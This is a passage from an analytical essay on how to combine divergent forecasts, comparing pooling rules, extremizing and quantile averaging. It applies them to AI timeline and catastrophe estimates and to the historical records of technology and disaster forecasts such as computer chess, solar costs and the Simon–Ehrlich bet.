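| Linear pool, 10.1% | 0.809 | 0.0101 | 2.30 | 0.106 |
| Geometric mean of odds, 1.7% | 0.966 | 0.0003 | 4.07 | 0.017 |

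The linear pool beats a random pick in all four columns, so it meets standard (a) on both scores whether or not there is a catastrophe. The geometric mean fails that standard on the Brier score if there is a catastrophe. On the log score, the geometric mean beats a random pick by 0.095 in either case, while almost all of the linear pool's gain comes when there is a catastrophe.

### What tests on resolved questions found

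On ordinary forecasting questions, the geometric mean of odds usually does a little better than the linear pool. Neyman reports this pattern in real data, and Jaime Sevilla, whose tests the thesis also cites, found it on 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The linear pool of users' forecasts had a Brier score of 0.138, the median 0.134 and the geometric mean of odds 0.130. Giving recent forecasts more weight improved the scores to 0.122, 0.121 and 0.116, so discounting stale forecasts helped more than changing the rule. On 330 more recent questions, with the same weighting, the linear pool scored 0.094 and the geometric mean 0.090, a difference of only 0.004.

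American football gave the opposite result. Reeves and Pennock, in *How and When to Listen to the Crowd*, analyse a contest in which thousands of people gave probabilities for professional games. The arithmetic mean beat the geometric mean and the averages based on odds, however many forecasts they combined. An odds-based average did better only when they could somehow identify the best forecasters beforehand and average those alone. (Averaging itself did very well: only 6 of 2,231 players beat the whole crowd's average.)

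These results don't show how to pool 20% and 0.12%. For forecasts of 30% and 60%, the linear pool gives 45% and the geometric mean of odds gives 44.5%, so questions of that kind barely distinguish the two rules. The tests also pool large crowds rather than two camps, and one extreme forecast has little weight in a large crowd. For 20% and 0.12%, the linear pool gives 10% and the geometric mean of odds gives 1.7%, and the choice between them depends on why the camps disagree. The RAND review in the first section found that people with similar training and the same data still reach very different conclusions about AI. That looks more like two rival models of the world than two sets of observations, which favours the linear pool. Someone who thinks the sceptics have evidence that the concerned camp has missed has reason to choose a lower figure.

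### Extremizing and the starting point

Both rules give an answer between the two forecasts, but sometimes the right answer is outside that range. In another of Neyman's examples, two experts forecast tomorrow's flip of a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. Both say 1/2 at first, then each sees one flip land heads and moves to 2/3. The right combined forecast is 2/3 if they saw the same flip, but 3/4 if they saw different flips, because the coin has then landed heads twice. Both rules give 2/3 in either case.

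The remedy is to extremize the pooled forecast, which means moving it further from the starting point. It should move further when the experts' evidence overlaps less.

A forecaster is calibrated if events she gives a 30% chance happen 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) describes a theorem by Ranjan and Gneiting that any weighted average (linear pool) of different calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated and too close to the base rate, the overall frequency of the event. Satopää and Ungar extend the result to forecasts of quantities such as economic growth.

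Averaging two calibrated forecasts can produce a miscalibrated one, as an extreme example from Arieli and colleagues shows. Suppose an event happens half the time. One expert knows nothing more and always says 50%, while the other knows the outcome and says 0% or 100%. Their average is always 25% or 75%, but the event never happens when the average is 25% and always happens when it is 75%.

For two forecasters with equal weights, the squared-error identity is enough for a proof. Let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be calibrated forecasts of an outcome *Y*, which is 1 or 0. Let *M* be their average, and let E stand for the mean over many questions. Calibration means that E[*X*₁*Y*] = E[*X*₁²], because *Y* averages 0.3 on the questions where *X*₁ is 0.3, and so on. The same is true of *X*₂. So:

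E[*MY*] = (E[*X*₁²] + E[*X*₂²])/2 = E[*M*²] + E[(*X*₁ − *X*₂)²]/4

If *M* were calibrated, E[*MY*] would equal E[*M*²]. The last term would then have to be zero, which happens only if the two forecasters always agree.

The theorem assumes that the forecasters are calibrated. The camps that said 90% and 10% were both badly overconfident, and their average of 50% exactly matched how often the events happened. Averaging pulls forecasts towards the base rate, which is a fault when the forecasters are calibrated but helps when they are overconfident.

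Extremizing also requires knowing what probability the forecasters started from. The popular version pushes the pooled forecast towards 0 or 1, whichever is nearer, which can be the wrong direction. Satopää and Ungar give the example of a region where it rains on 20% of days. If the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%, the forecasters have seen signs of rain, so extremizing should raise the forecast, not lower it. In an example from *Average probabilities, not log odds*, two experts with independent evidence both say 25%. Their combined forecast should be 10% if they started from 50%, since each found evidence against the event, but 50% if they started from 10%, since each found evidence for it.

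Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, calculate how much knowing the starting forecast helps when combining experts' forecasts of quantities. They measure how far a rule improves on the starting forecast, as a share of the improvement possible with all the experts' evidence. They formally assume that each extra expert's evidence adds less than the last. With two experts, picking one at random guarantees 50% of the possible improvement and averaging guarantees 70.6%, which no rule can beat without knowing the starting forecast. Extremizing, or moving the average further from a known starting forecast, raises the guarantee to 76.0%, so most of the gain over picking at random comes from plain averaging.

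On Metaculus, extremizing can start from the share of questions that resolve "yes". In Sevilla's comparison, extremizing from 50% improved the recency-weighted geometric mean's score from 0.116 to 0.111, and extremizing from the actual share, 36%, improved it to 0.106. But nobody could have known that exact share beforehand, and Sevilla tuned the amount of extremizing in the 50% version to the same questions.

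There is no such record for AI catastrophe, and the camps don't agree on a starting point. One could start from how rarely anything has killed a large part of humanity, from what has happened when a more capable group met a less capable one, or from an assumption of ignorance. The table takes the 1.7% from the geometric mean and doubles its distance from the starting point in log odds. According to Neyman, doubling worked well on real data in a 2014 study by Satopää and colleagues. For two forecasters, doubling amounts to treating their evidence as independent.

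| Starting point | Extremized forecast |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.03% |
| 10% | 0.27% |
| 1% | 2.9% |
| 0.1% | 23% |

The results range from below the sceptical camp's forecast to above the concerned camp's. The camps also share much of their evidence, so the case for extremizing here is weak.

### Averaging dates and averaging probabilities

A full timeline gives a probability for every year. Suppose a fast camp gives AGI a 60% chance by 2030 and a 90% chance by 2045, while a slow camp gives it 5% and 30%. The linear pool averages the two camps' probabilities for each year, giving 32.5% by 2030 and 60% by 2045. The table adds invented figures for two more years.

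| AGI by | Fast camp | Slow camp | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 60% | 5% | 32.5% |
| 2035 | 80% | 10% | 45% |
| 2045 | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| 2055 | 95% | 65% | 80% |

The pooled probability rises by about eight percentage points a year from 2027 to 2030, 1.5 points a year from 2035 to 2045, and 2 points a year over the following decade. The pooled distribution therefore has two humps, a tall one before 2030 and a low one around 2050, with a dip between them. Two humps are common when the camps are far apart and each is fairly confident in its dates. If either camp spreads its probability widely, the dip can disappear.

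The other method averages quantiles, which are the dates by which each camp's forecast reaches a given probability. It averages the two 10% dates, then the two medians, and so on.

| Chance of AGI | Fast camp | Slow camp | Average of the dates | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2027 | 2035 | 2031 | 2028 |
| 50% | 2029 | 2051 | 2040 | 2038 |
| 90% | 2045 | 2071 | 2058 | 2066 |

The medians are only two years apart, but averaging the dates gives a much narrower range. It also puts the chance of AGI by 2030 below 10%, even though one camp says 60%.

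The evidence on whether to average probabilities or quantiles is mixed. Lichtendahl and colleagues (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, show that both methods give the same mean but averaging quantiles always gives the lower variance. On professional forecasts of American economic growth and inflation, averaging quantiles did better, even when averaging probabilities (the linear pool) was already overconfident. Knüppel and Krüger (2019), in *Forecast Uncertainty, Disagreement, and the Linear Pool*, also criticize the linear pool's extra width, concluding that disagreement between forecasters doesn't help predict the size of the coming error once their own stated uncertainty is taken into account. In their tests, a combination that ignores disagreement gave better forecasts, sometimes much better.

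*Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) finds that averaging quantiles was less well calibrated than the linear pool in 49 studies where experts gave ranges for quantities in their own fields. The true values of 580 quantities were known, so Cooke could test whether they fell inside the ranges about as often as they should. At the usual 5% threshold, averaged quantiles failed the test in 28 studies and the linear pool failed in 2.

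Cooke's explanation is that the spread of averaged quantiles doesn't depend on how far apart the experts are. For a linear pool of two forecasts with means *μ*₁ and *μ*₂ and standard deviations *σ*₁ and *σ*₂, the variance is:

(*σ*₁² + *σ*₂²)/2 + (*μ*₁ − *μ*₂)²/4

The second term is the quarter of the squared gap from the previous section. Suppose two camps expect AGI around 2028 and 2050, each with a standard deviation of 5 years and the same shape of distribution. The linear pool has a standard deviation of about 12 years. Averaging quantiles gives a mean of 2039 with a standard deviation of only 5 years, which is more confidence than either forecast justifies when the camps disagree by two decades.

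The result that applies depends on whether the individual forecasts are too narrow. In *Combining Predictive Distributions*, Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) show that linear pooling tends to widen distributions, which they say helps explain why it works well when forecasts are too narrow. In Cooke's data, only 140 of 530 experts passed the accuracy test individually. If the fast and slow camps have narrow ranges and medians twenty years apart, at least one camp is probably overconfident, so their case looks more like Cooke's than like a survey of economists forecasting next year's growth.

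Averaging dates also fails when a forecaster thinks AGI may never come. The median expert on the LEAP panel gives a 20% chance that most of the panel won't agree this century that AGI exists, so there is no 90% date to average in that forecast. A linear pool can include "never" as one more outcome.

Epoch AI, a research group, used both probability rules in a review of AI timelines that covers forecasts up to 2022. It combined five formal models with a weighted linear pool, because the models start from different assumptions, and got a median date of 2089 for AGI or similarly transformative AI. It combined five judgements by people or groups with the geometric mean of odds, because each person or group had already tried to take everything into account, and got a median of 2045.

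Most of the 44-year difference comes from the forecasts themselves, although Epoch AI warns that such results depend heavily on the method. Combining the models' forecasts using the geometric mean of odds, with the same weights, gives about a 51% chance by 2100, so their median would still fall in the 2090s or so. For the judgements, a linear pool and the geometric mean both give 57% by 2050. The two rules agree closely because the judgements for 2050 ranged only from 40% to 63%.

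### Does the middle describe a possible world?

An average can also be a date that nobody expects. AGI might arrive within a few years if AI soon automates its own research, or not until the second half of the century if that fails. If those are the only two possibilities, AGI won't arrive around 2040, even if the average forecast falls there.

This is a good objection to averaging dates. In the invented example, the average of the two medians is 2040, in the middle of the dip between the humps. A date can still be the best single answer under squared error without being a likely one. If AGI will arrive in either 2028 or 2050, with equal chances, a forecast of 2039 has an expected squared error of 121, while either of the real possibilities has 242. But 2039 is certain to miss by 11 years, which makes it useless to someone who needs to be right to within five. (How to plan around a forecast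 with two humps is a question for a later section.)

The objection mostly doesn't apply to the linear pool, which keeps both peaks and doesn't imply that AGI will arrive between them. Similarly, pooling 20% and 0.12% gives about 10%, which is the chance of catastrophe for a reader who can't tell which camp is right, not a forecast of a world in between.

The camps mostly don't rule out the middle, although the objection also assumes they do. In Epoch AI's review, all five judgement-based forecasts gave AGI a 20% to 45% chance of arriving between 2030 and 2050. The formal models were more divided. One put the chance at 39% and another at 24%, but the other three put it at only 4% or 5%. Among current forecasters, even Lifland and colleagues, who are near the fast end, leave at least a 35% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work won't arrive before 2028. A date in the 2030s or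 2040s may be less likely than the camps' average suggests, but few forecasters on either side would call it impossible.

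## Did past forecasts of technology fall on both sides of the truth?

Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated technology, but within a single field they have often all erred in the same direction. In the 1960s they overestimated most technologies but underestimated electronics. Around 2010, nearly everyone who modelled solar power underestimated it. An average can beat the closer camp, standard (b), only if the camps err in opposite directions, so averaging solar forecasts would mostly have failed that standard.

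Most reviews of old forecasts count how many came true rather than comparing opposing camps, so they give little evidence of whether the misses were too optimistic or too pessimistic. But a hit rate can show when a middle position would have beaten both camps. If an enthusiast gives every forecast on a list a 90% chance and a sceptic gives every one 10%, their average has the best Brier score when between 30% and 70% of the list comes true, as in the previous section.

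### What the reviews found

In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by 2000. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight judges from science and industry rate the list on a five-point scale. About 45% of the forecasts counted as accurate, meaning their average rating was "Okay" or better. The judges gave some of their best ratings to cheap worldwide communication and the business use of computers, and some of their worst to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

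Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of these estimates. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, reads this as a belief that 90–95% of the list would come true. On that reading, they were badly overconfident and are a real example of the enthusiast. With 45% of the list accurate, a forecaster who gave every item a 90% chance has a mean Brier score of 0.45, and a hypothetical sceptic who gave every item 10% has 0.37. The average of their forecasts, 50%, has a score of 0.25.

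The enthusiast would have done best on computers and communication, though, because about 80% of those forecasts were accurate, compared with less than half in the other fields.

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) report a project for the US Department of Defense that checked 310 forecasts from many sources against what happened. They counted a forecast as successful if its timing was off by no more than 30% of its time horizon, or three years for a ten-year forecast. Forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded 38–39% of the time, and longer ones only 14%.

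This rule allows a larger error for more distant dates. A forecast made in 2026 that AGI will arrive in 2028 would have to be right to within about seven months, while a forecast of 2050 could be off by seven years. The long-range forecasts did worse despite the larger margin.

A follow-up, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), didn't find the same decline. It analysed 423 forecasts made at least ten years ahead, on subjects including population and energy as well as technology, and found no time frame more accurate than another. Both studies report that most or all forecasting methods beat an uninformed guess, but Muehlhauser, who commissioned the follow-up, doesn't find their models of such a guess convincing.

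The most favourable results come from military technology. Kott and Perconti's *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018) covers 81 statements about 2020 from five sources written in the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists rated how true each statement was, from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.76. As on Kahn and Wiener's list, forecasts of information technologies did better, averaging 0.87 for sensing, command and electronic warfare, against 0.65 for weapons, protection and vehicles.

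That 0.76 isn't comparable with the 14% for long-range forecasts in Fye and colleagues. Kott and Perconti gave partial credit and required only that a working system exist somewhere by 2020, even if no army had adopted it. They also couldn't count technologies that nobody in the 1990s had predicted.

### How much the grading matters

The inventor Ray Kurzweil claims that 86% of his predictions have been correct. Dan Luu, a programmer who reviewed the records of well-known futurists, graded a Wikipedia list often cited for that figure and found 7% correct. Much of the gap comes from predictions that were partly right, or right about the technology but wrong about how people would use it.

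The share of predictions judged true can depend on how the grades are combined. In a 2020 project, volunteers graded 105 predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999 about 2019. About 12% of the individual grades were "true", but when Luu averaged the grades for each prediction, only 3 of the 105 rounded to "true".

Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, judges a different group more favorably. He asked Arb Research, a consultancy, to score the non-fiction predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they are known for their novels rather than for accurate predictions. Among predictions at least 30 years ahead, 44% of Asimov's were correct, 47% of Clarke's and 32% of Heinlein's.

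Those percentages leave out every prediction that Arb marked as ambiguous or a near miss. Luu objects that a near miss is still a miss. If all the omitted predictions counted as wrong, the figures would fall to 35%, 40% and 28%. The effect is larger on small samples. In Karnofsky's strictest category, which covers difficult technological predictions with a definite date, Asimov got 5 right and 1 wrong, or 83%. Counting the 4 omitted ambiguous cases or near misses as wrong lowers that to 50%.

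Luu also thinks some of the items Arb marked as correct aren't predictions at all. One is only that people "may well" use computers to the full to foster creativity, which no outcome could contradict. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model extract and grade predictions from one Asimov article. Of the 10 predictions that matched Arb's, the model gave 7 the same grade, and it was generally harsher.

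The table shows which forecaster would have had the best Brier score on each set.

| Forecasts graded | Share correct | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener, all fields (Albright) | 45% | Average, 50% |
| Kahn and Wiener, computers and communication (Albright) | 80% | Enthusiast, 90% |
| Up to ten years ahead (Fye and colleagues) | 38–39% | Average |
| More than ten years ahead (Fye and colleagues) | 14% | Sceptic, 10% |
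| Military technology (Kott and Perconti) | 76% | Enthusiast |
| Heinlein, near misses left out (Karnofsky) | 32% | Average |
| Heinlein, near misses counted as wrong | 28% | Sceptic |
| Kurzweil, own count | 86% | Enthusiast |
| Kurzweil (Luu) | 7% | Sceptic |

The average does best on several sets of forecasts, but a stricter or more generous grader could often have made one side the winner. The sceptic in this comparison is also hypothetical, because real sceptics seldom put a probability on each item in the enthusiasts' lists. This means nobody can score the two camps' actual forecasts against each other.

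Muehlhauser (2019) concludes in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that it is hard to learn much from exercises like these. Forecasters rarely stated how confident they were, and there is usually no simple forecast from the same period to show how hard the questions were. Many forecasts are also too vague to grade. For example, a 1964 forecast that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988 didn't specify how accurate they had to be.

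### Too early or too late?

Mullins and Fye et al. both find that forecasters date events too late about as often as too early. If so, two forecasts of the same event should often fall on opposite sides of the true date. But Mullins measures a forecast's error as the gap between the predicted date and the date the event happened. This leaves out forecasts whose predicted date has passed without the event happening, all of which were too early.

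Measuring errors only for events that have happened could hide a strong bias. Suppose forecasters predict dates for 100 events, and all those dates have passed. Thirty events happened earlier than predicted, 30 happened later, and 40 haven't happened. The measured errors are evenly balanced, but 70 of the 100 forecasts were too early.

The direction of error in the Kahn and Wiener list also depends on the field. In *The future is not what it used to be*, Kay (1998) argues that someone in 1966 who projected past progress in materials, transport, drugs and ways of living would have expected far more change than occurred, as the Hudson Institute did. Kay thinks the same method would have led to an underestimate only in electronics.

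Optimists and sceptics are sometimes each right about different questions. In Kott and Perconti's collection, a 1991 novel by Ralph Peters puts an electromagnetic gun on an airborne gunship, while the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon correctly expected no such guns on aircraft or ground vehicles. But O'Hanlon wrongly expected networks to lack the capacity to distribute images on the battlefield. In a 1996 magazine article, Richard Newman correctly predicted that soldiers' helmet cameras would feed live video into the network. Averaging an optimist's probabilities with a sceptic's would do well over a mixture of questions like these, but badly over a list drawn only from electronics or only from guns.

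An older review suggests that the two kinds of forecaster can be about equally accurate. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared Americans' predictions with the outcomes and found that fewer than half had come true or were on their way to it. Predictions that things would stay the same and predictions of change did not differ significantly in accuracy. Specific expertise made no difference either, which would have made it hard for a reader to pick the better camp, as standard (c) requires.

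### Computer chess

In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked this optimism in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 paper for RAND. He argued that programs of the time couldn't play even amateur chess, and that people don't find good moves by searching through possibilities as a program does. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 29 years after Simon and Newell's deadline.

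Dreyfus gave no date, and later said that the paper described existing programs and didn't claim computers could never play well. Many readers took it to mean "never", which can't be averaged with 1968. Replacing "never" with a very late year doesn't help, because the average then depends on the year chosen. With 2100 the average is 2034, and with 3000 it is 2484.

The table shows how the average would have done with various dates from an imaginary pessimist.

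| Pessimist's date | Average with 1968 | Average misses 1997 by | Pessimist misses by | Closest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | mid-1976 | about 20 years | 12 years | Pessimist |
| 2010 | 1989 | 8 | 13 | Average |
| 2050 | 2009 | 12 | 53 | Average |
| 2100 | 2034 | 37 | 103 | Simon and Newell |
| Never | None | – | – | – |

Averaging Simon and Newell's forecast with any pessimistic date from 2007 to 2083 would have given a date closer to the truth than either forecast. The range is that wide because Simon and Newell missed by so much. Even a sceptic's date that was 80 years too late would have improved their forecast when averaged with it.

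A forecast of "never" can still be averaged with others if the forecasts are probabilities. Suppose one person is certain that a computer will beat the world chess champion in a match by the end of 1968, and another is certain that this will never happen. Their linear pool, the average of their probabilities, is 50% for every year from 1968 on. Suppose the forecasts are scored at the end of each year from 1968 to 2025 on whether a computer has won such a match. The answer is "no" for the first 29 years and "yes" for the next 29. Each forecaster has a mean Brier score of 0.5, and the pool has 0.25, so the pool beats both.

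That result depends on when the forecasts are scored. In 1996, a forecast of "never" had not yet been proved wrong. Sceptics can also be right when they make more limited claims. In 1968 David Levy, a Scottish chess master, bet that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years, and won.

Other early forecasts were too optimistic, like the one about chess. Simon and Newell also expected a computer to discover and prove an important new theorem within ten years. A program did settle the Robbins problem, an algebra question open since the 1930s, but not until 1996. In 1965 Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within twenty years.

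### Dated forecasts of human-level AI

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, going back to the 1950s. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years away. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts' dates looked much like those of non-experts, and that predictions already proved wrong looked much like newer ones.

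Katja Grace, whose 2023 survey of AI researchers appears in the first section, reported in 2016 that the comparison with non-experts was wrong because of a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The correction removes their evidence that expertise makes no difference, but it doesn't show that the experts were accurate.

The failed predictions in this collection don't show that forecasts of AGI are usually too early, either. Until AGI arrives, the only forecasts that can be proven wrong are those that were too early, so counting failures makes the fast camp look bad even if its later forecasts turn out to be accurate.

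If forecasters always put AGI about 20 years away, they would share a bias that changes direction over time. If AGI arrives in 2040, forecasts made before 2020 will have given dates that were too early, and those made after 2020 will have given dates that were too late. The full record would contain errors on both sides, but at any one time nearly everyone would be wrong in the same direction, so averaging that year's forecasts would remove very little of the error.

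### Solar power

Forecasts of solar costs are a well-documented case of shared bias. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Rupert Way, Matthew Ives and colleagues, 2022) compiled 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections came from integrated assessment models, which represent the economy, energy and climate together and which governments use to plan climate policy. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year and none reached 6%, but costs actually fell by about 15% a year.

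The table converts those rates into costs. It adds a pessimist who expects no fall in costs, and gives the optimist a rate of 6%, slightly more than any of the models projected.

| Forecast for 2010–2020 | Fall per year | Cost in 2020, as a share of 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 0% | 100% |
| Average of the 2,905 projections | 2.6% | 77% |
| Average of pessimist and optimist | 3% | 74% |
| Optimist | 6% | 54% |
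| Outcome | 15% | 20% |

The average of the two extremes meets standard (a) on squared error, as it always does, but it misses by far more than the optimistic forecast. Thousands of projections didn't help because they were all too low.

Experts also underestimated progress in energy technologies. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition* (2021), Jing Meng, Rupert Way and colleagues tested older forecasts of six energy technologies against costs in 2019. Some forecasts came from interviews and surveys of experts, and others from simple models that extend past trends, assuming that costs fall at a steady rate over time or by a steady percentage each time total production doubles. The trend models' medians were closer to the actual costs, and their ranges included those costs much more often, but both methods underestimated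 progress in almost all the technologies. Where both were too pessimistic, the trend model alone would have been more accurate than an average of its forecast and the experts', so the average fails standard (c) as well.

Optimists outside the official bodies came closer, but sometimes their forecasts were also too low. In 2010 the International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, projected that the world would have 180 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2024, but the world reached that level in early 2015. Also in 2010, the environmental group Greenpeace published scenarios with 335 gigawatts by 2020, or 439 with faster action. The actual figure for 2020 was about 710. Greenpeace meant these scenarios as a programme to aim for and expected them to look radical. Its most ambitious scenario was still too low, so averaging it with the agency's projection would have been less accurate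 than using the scenario alone.

Including Kurzweil's forecast would have put the truth between the forecasts again. In 2008 he said that solar energy use was doubling every two years and, at that rate, would meet all the world's energy needs in twenty years. The world had about 15 gigawatts of solar capacity at the end of 2008, so six doublings would have made 960 gigawatts by the end of 2020. The actual figure was about 710 gigawatts. If the agency's forecast for 2020 was as high as 180 gigawatts, the level it projected for 2024, it was 530 too low, while Kurzweil's rate gives a figure 250 too high. Their ordinary average, 570, is 140 too low.

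So a futurist with a poor overall record could have made the average more accurate than either forecast, because his error was in the opposite direction. Davis-Stober and colleagues describe this effect in their work on wise crowds. But the average's advantage depends on measuring error in gigawatts. The geometric mean of the same two forecasts is about 416 gigawatts, which is too low by a factor of 1.7, while Kurzweil's rate is too high by a factor of only 1.35.

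The forecast for nuclear power, by contrast, was too high. According to the *World Nuclear Industry Status Report*, the International Atomic Energy Agency forecast in the early 1970s that the world would have 3,600–5,000 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000. The actual figure was about 350. Even the low end of the forecast was about ten times too high, and the middle of the range was further off.

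### When the middle did well

The solar and nuclear examples are famous because the forecasts were so wrong, which makes them a poor guide to how often the truth lies outside the range. Muehlhauser complains that people usually argue about long-range forecasting with similarly selective examples. Those who think it is possible list old forecasts that look prescient, and those who think it is impossible list embarrassing ones.

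Collecting embarrassing forecasts from both sides also makes the middle look better than it is. People often cite Simon and Newell's ten-year forecast for chess as an example of excessive optimism. On the pessimistic side, they cite Steve Ballmer, then head of Microsoft, who predicted that the iPhone had no chance of a significant market share. Someone who reads only these failures will conclude that extreme forecasts are usually wrong, because the list leaves out the extreme forecasts that came true.

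The systematic reviews avoid some of this selection. Albright, Fye and colleagues, and Kott and Perconti all found that forecasts about computing and information did better than forecasts about other technologies. Albright's explanation is that computers and communications had already been getting steadily better and cheaper by 1967, so forecasters could extend a visible trend. Fye and colleagues also found that quantitative methods were best at predicting when something would happen, while experts were best at predicting whether it would.

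When a technology has a steady trend and many forecasters expect, without good reason, that it will slow down, the outcome tends to be near the optimistic end of the forecasts or beyond it. Solar costs are the clearest case. When enthusiasts have no such trend and rely on what seems technically possible, as with hibernation, their dates tend to be too early and the sceptics do better. A middle position has the best chance on a mixture of both kinds of technology, or when nobody can tell which kind they are dealing with.

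A trend is a much better guide to the quantity it measures than to how people will use it. Luu gives the example of Patrick Dixon, a futurist who was roughly right that phone lines would get cheaper but wrongly concluded that homes would have many of them. Kurzweil often extended exponential growth to areas where it didn't exist. In 2001 he expected that within a decade, medical progress would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year. American life expectancy was rising by about 0.2 years annually at the time.

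AI forecasts include both kinds of question. The length of software task that AI can complete has a measured trend, and the record of computing and solar power is a reason not to assume that the trend will slow. AGI also depends on abilities that nobody has measured for as long, and on whether success at software carries over to other work. Dixon's phone lines and Simon's twenty-year forecast are closer precedents for that step.

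## How have forecasts of disaster fared, and what does survival prove?

Several famous forecasts of disaster were far too pessimistic, but in March 2020 most infectious disease experts underestimated COVID-19. Past false alarms are a reason to discount the next warning, but a poor reason to put the risk near zero, because a run of quiet years is compatible with a fairly high yearly risk, and nobody would be left to record an extinction. The comparisons of calm, alarmed and middle forecasts here use standard (b), which requires the average to beat the closer camp.

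### Famine

In 1968 the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich published *The Population Bomb*. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the book predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate. Ehrlich later expected 65 million of the dead to be Americans and gave fair odds that England would not exist by 2000, according to Retro Report.

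According to an encyclopedia article on *The Population Bomb*, the death rate instead fell from 13 per 1,000 people a year in 1965–74 to 10 per 1,000 in 1985–90, while calories per person rose by 24%. Famines did kill millions after 1968, but the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Real Population Bomb*, an opinion piece from a free-market advocacy group, argues that none was caused by world food production falling behind population. The optimistic forecast, that death rates would keep falling, was the closest. A middle forecast of no change would have been too high.

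Ehrlich estimated in 2009 that 200–300 million people had died of hunger since 1968. Even by his estimate, about 50–75 million people died per decade, well under half the number his book had forecast for the 1970s alone.

### The bet on metals

The economist Julian Simon thought that human ingenuity would keep making resources cheaper, and in October 1980 he and Ehrlich bet $1,000 on it. Simon let Ehrlich choose the commodities, which Crossing Wall Street's *Keeping Tabs on Economic Bets* lists as copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. Simon would pay Ehrlich if their inflation-adjusted price rose over ten years, and Ehrlich would pay Simon if it fell. *The Simon–Ehrlich bet re‐examined* (Pooley and Tupy, 2020) reports that the price fell by 36% and that Ehrlich posted a cheque in October 1990, so the calm forecast won again. A forecast of no change, halfway between a rise and a fall,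 would have missed by 36%.

Simon might have lost in another decade, though:

- Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009), in *Luck or Skill*, tracked the same five metals from 1900 to 2007 and found that Ehrlich would have won most ten-year bets.
- The economics blog Sex, Drugs and Economics (2022) describes a study by Emmett and Grabowski that runs to 2015 and has Ehrlich winning slightly more often.
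- Pooley and Tupy, using data from 1900 to 2019, find that Simon would have won 69.9% of the time if one leaves out war years.
- Marginal Revolution's *Revisiting Simon-Ehrlich* (2010) relays a count by the investor Paul Kedrosky, in which Simon wins eight of the ten bets starting in the 1980s and Ehrlich six of the ten starting in the 1990s.

If Ehrlich had given a rise in price a 90% chance in every decade and Simon 10%, their average would, as in the earlier examples, have the best Brier score when prices rose in 30% to 70% of the decades. Emmett and Grabowski's result is comfortably inside that range, and Pooley and Tupy's, at about 30%, is only just inside it. So the average lost the famous bet but would have beaten both men over a century of such bets. For bets starting in the 1980s, prices rose in only 20% of cases, and Simon's 10% would have done better. (Ten-year windows that start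 a year apart share nine of their years, so a century holds only about ten separate tests.)

Simon and Ehrlich both cared more about the long run than about any one decade, according to Econlib's *A Longer Term Simon Ehrlich Bet*. Long-run prices don't settle the bet either, because the result depends on the starting year and on how price is measured. Kirchner's *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years* finds that only copper and chromium cost more in real terms in 2024 than in 1980, which favours Simon, but that only copper and nickel cost less than in 1900, which favours Ehrlich. Pooley and Tupy find that the five metals became 87% cheaper between 1900 and 2019 when measured by the working time needed to buy them.

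### The Limits to Growth

*The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 bestseller, used a computer model called World3 to produce several scenarios based on different assumptions. The model simulates how population, industrial output, food, services, pollution and non-renewable resources affect one another, according to the Club of Rome's *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (2021). The book concluded that food production, industrial output and finally population would decline within the 21st century if the world kept pursuing growth.

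Graham Turner compared the scenarios with 30 years of data in 2008 and with 40 years in 2012. Nebel and colleagues' *Recalibration of limits to growth* (2023) reports that the "standard run", which ends in collapse, fit best both times. Gaya Herrington's *Update to limits to growth* (2021) tested four scenarios from a later version of the model, and the standard run was no longer among the two closest to the data. Growth stops within a decade or so in both of the closest scenarios, but only one ends in collapse. When Nebel and colleagues then refitted the model to recent data, it still produced a collapse, with most of the peaks higher and a few years later.

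None of this yet shows whether the calm, the alarmed or the middle forecast was closest, though people often cite the book as a failed prophecy. A scenario in which growth continues until the 2020s and then reverses will match the data for fifty years whether or not the reversal comes, and so will a calm forecast of steady growth. The scenarios were still fairly close together in 2020.

### Nuclear war

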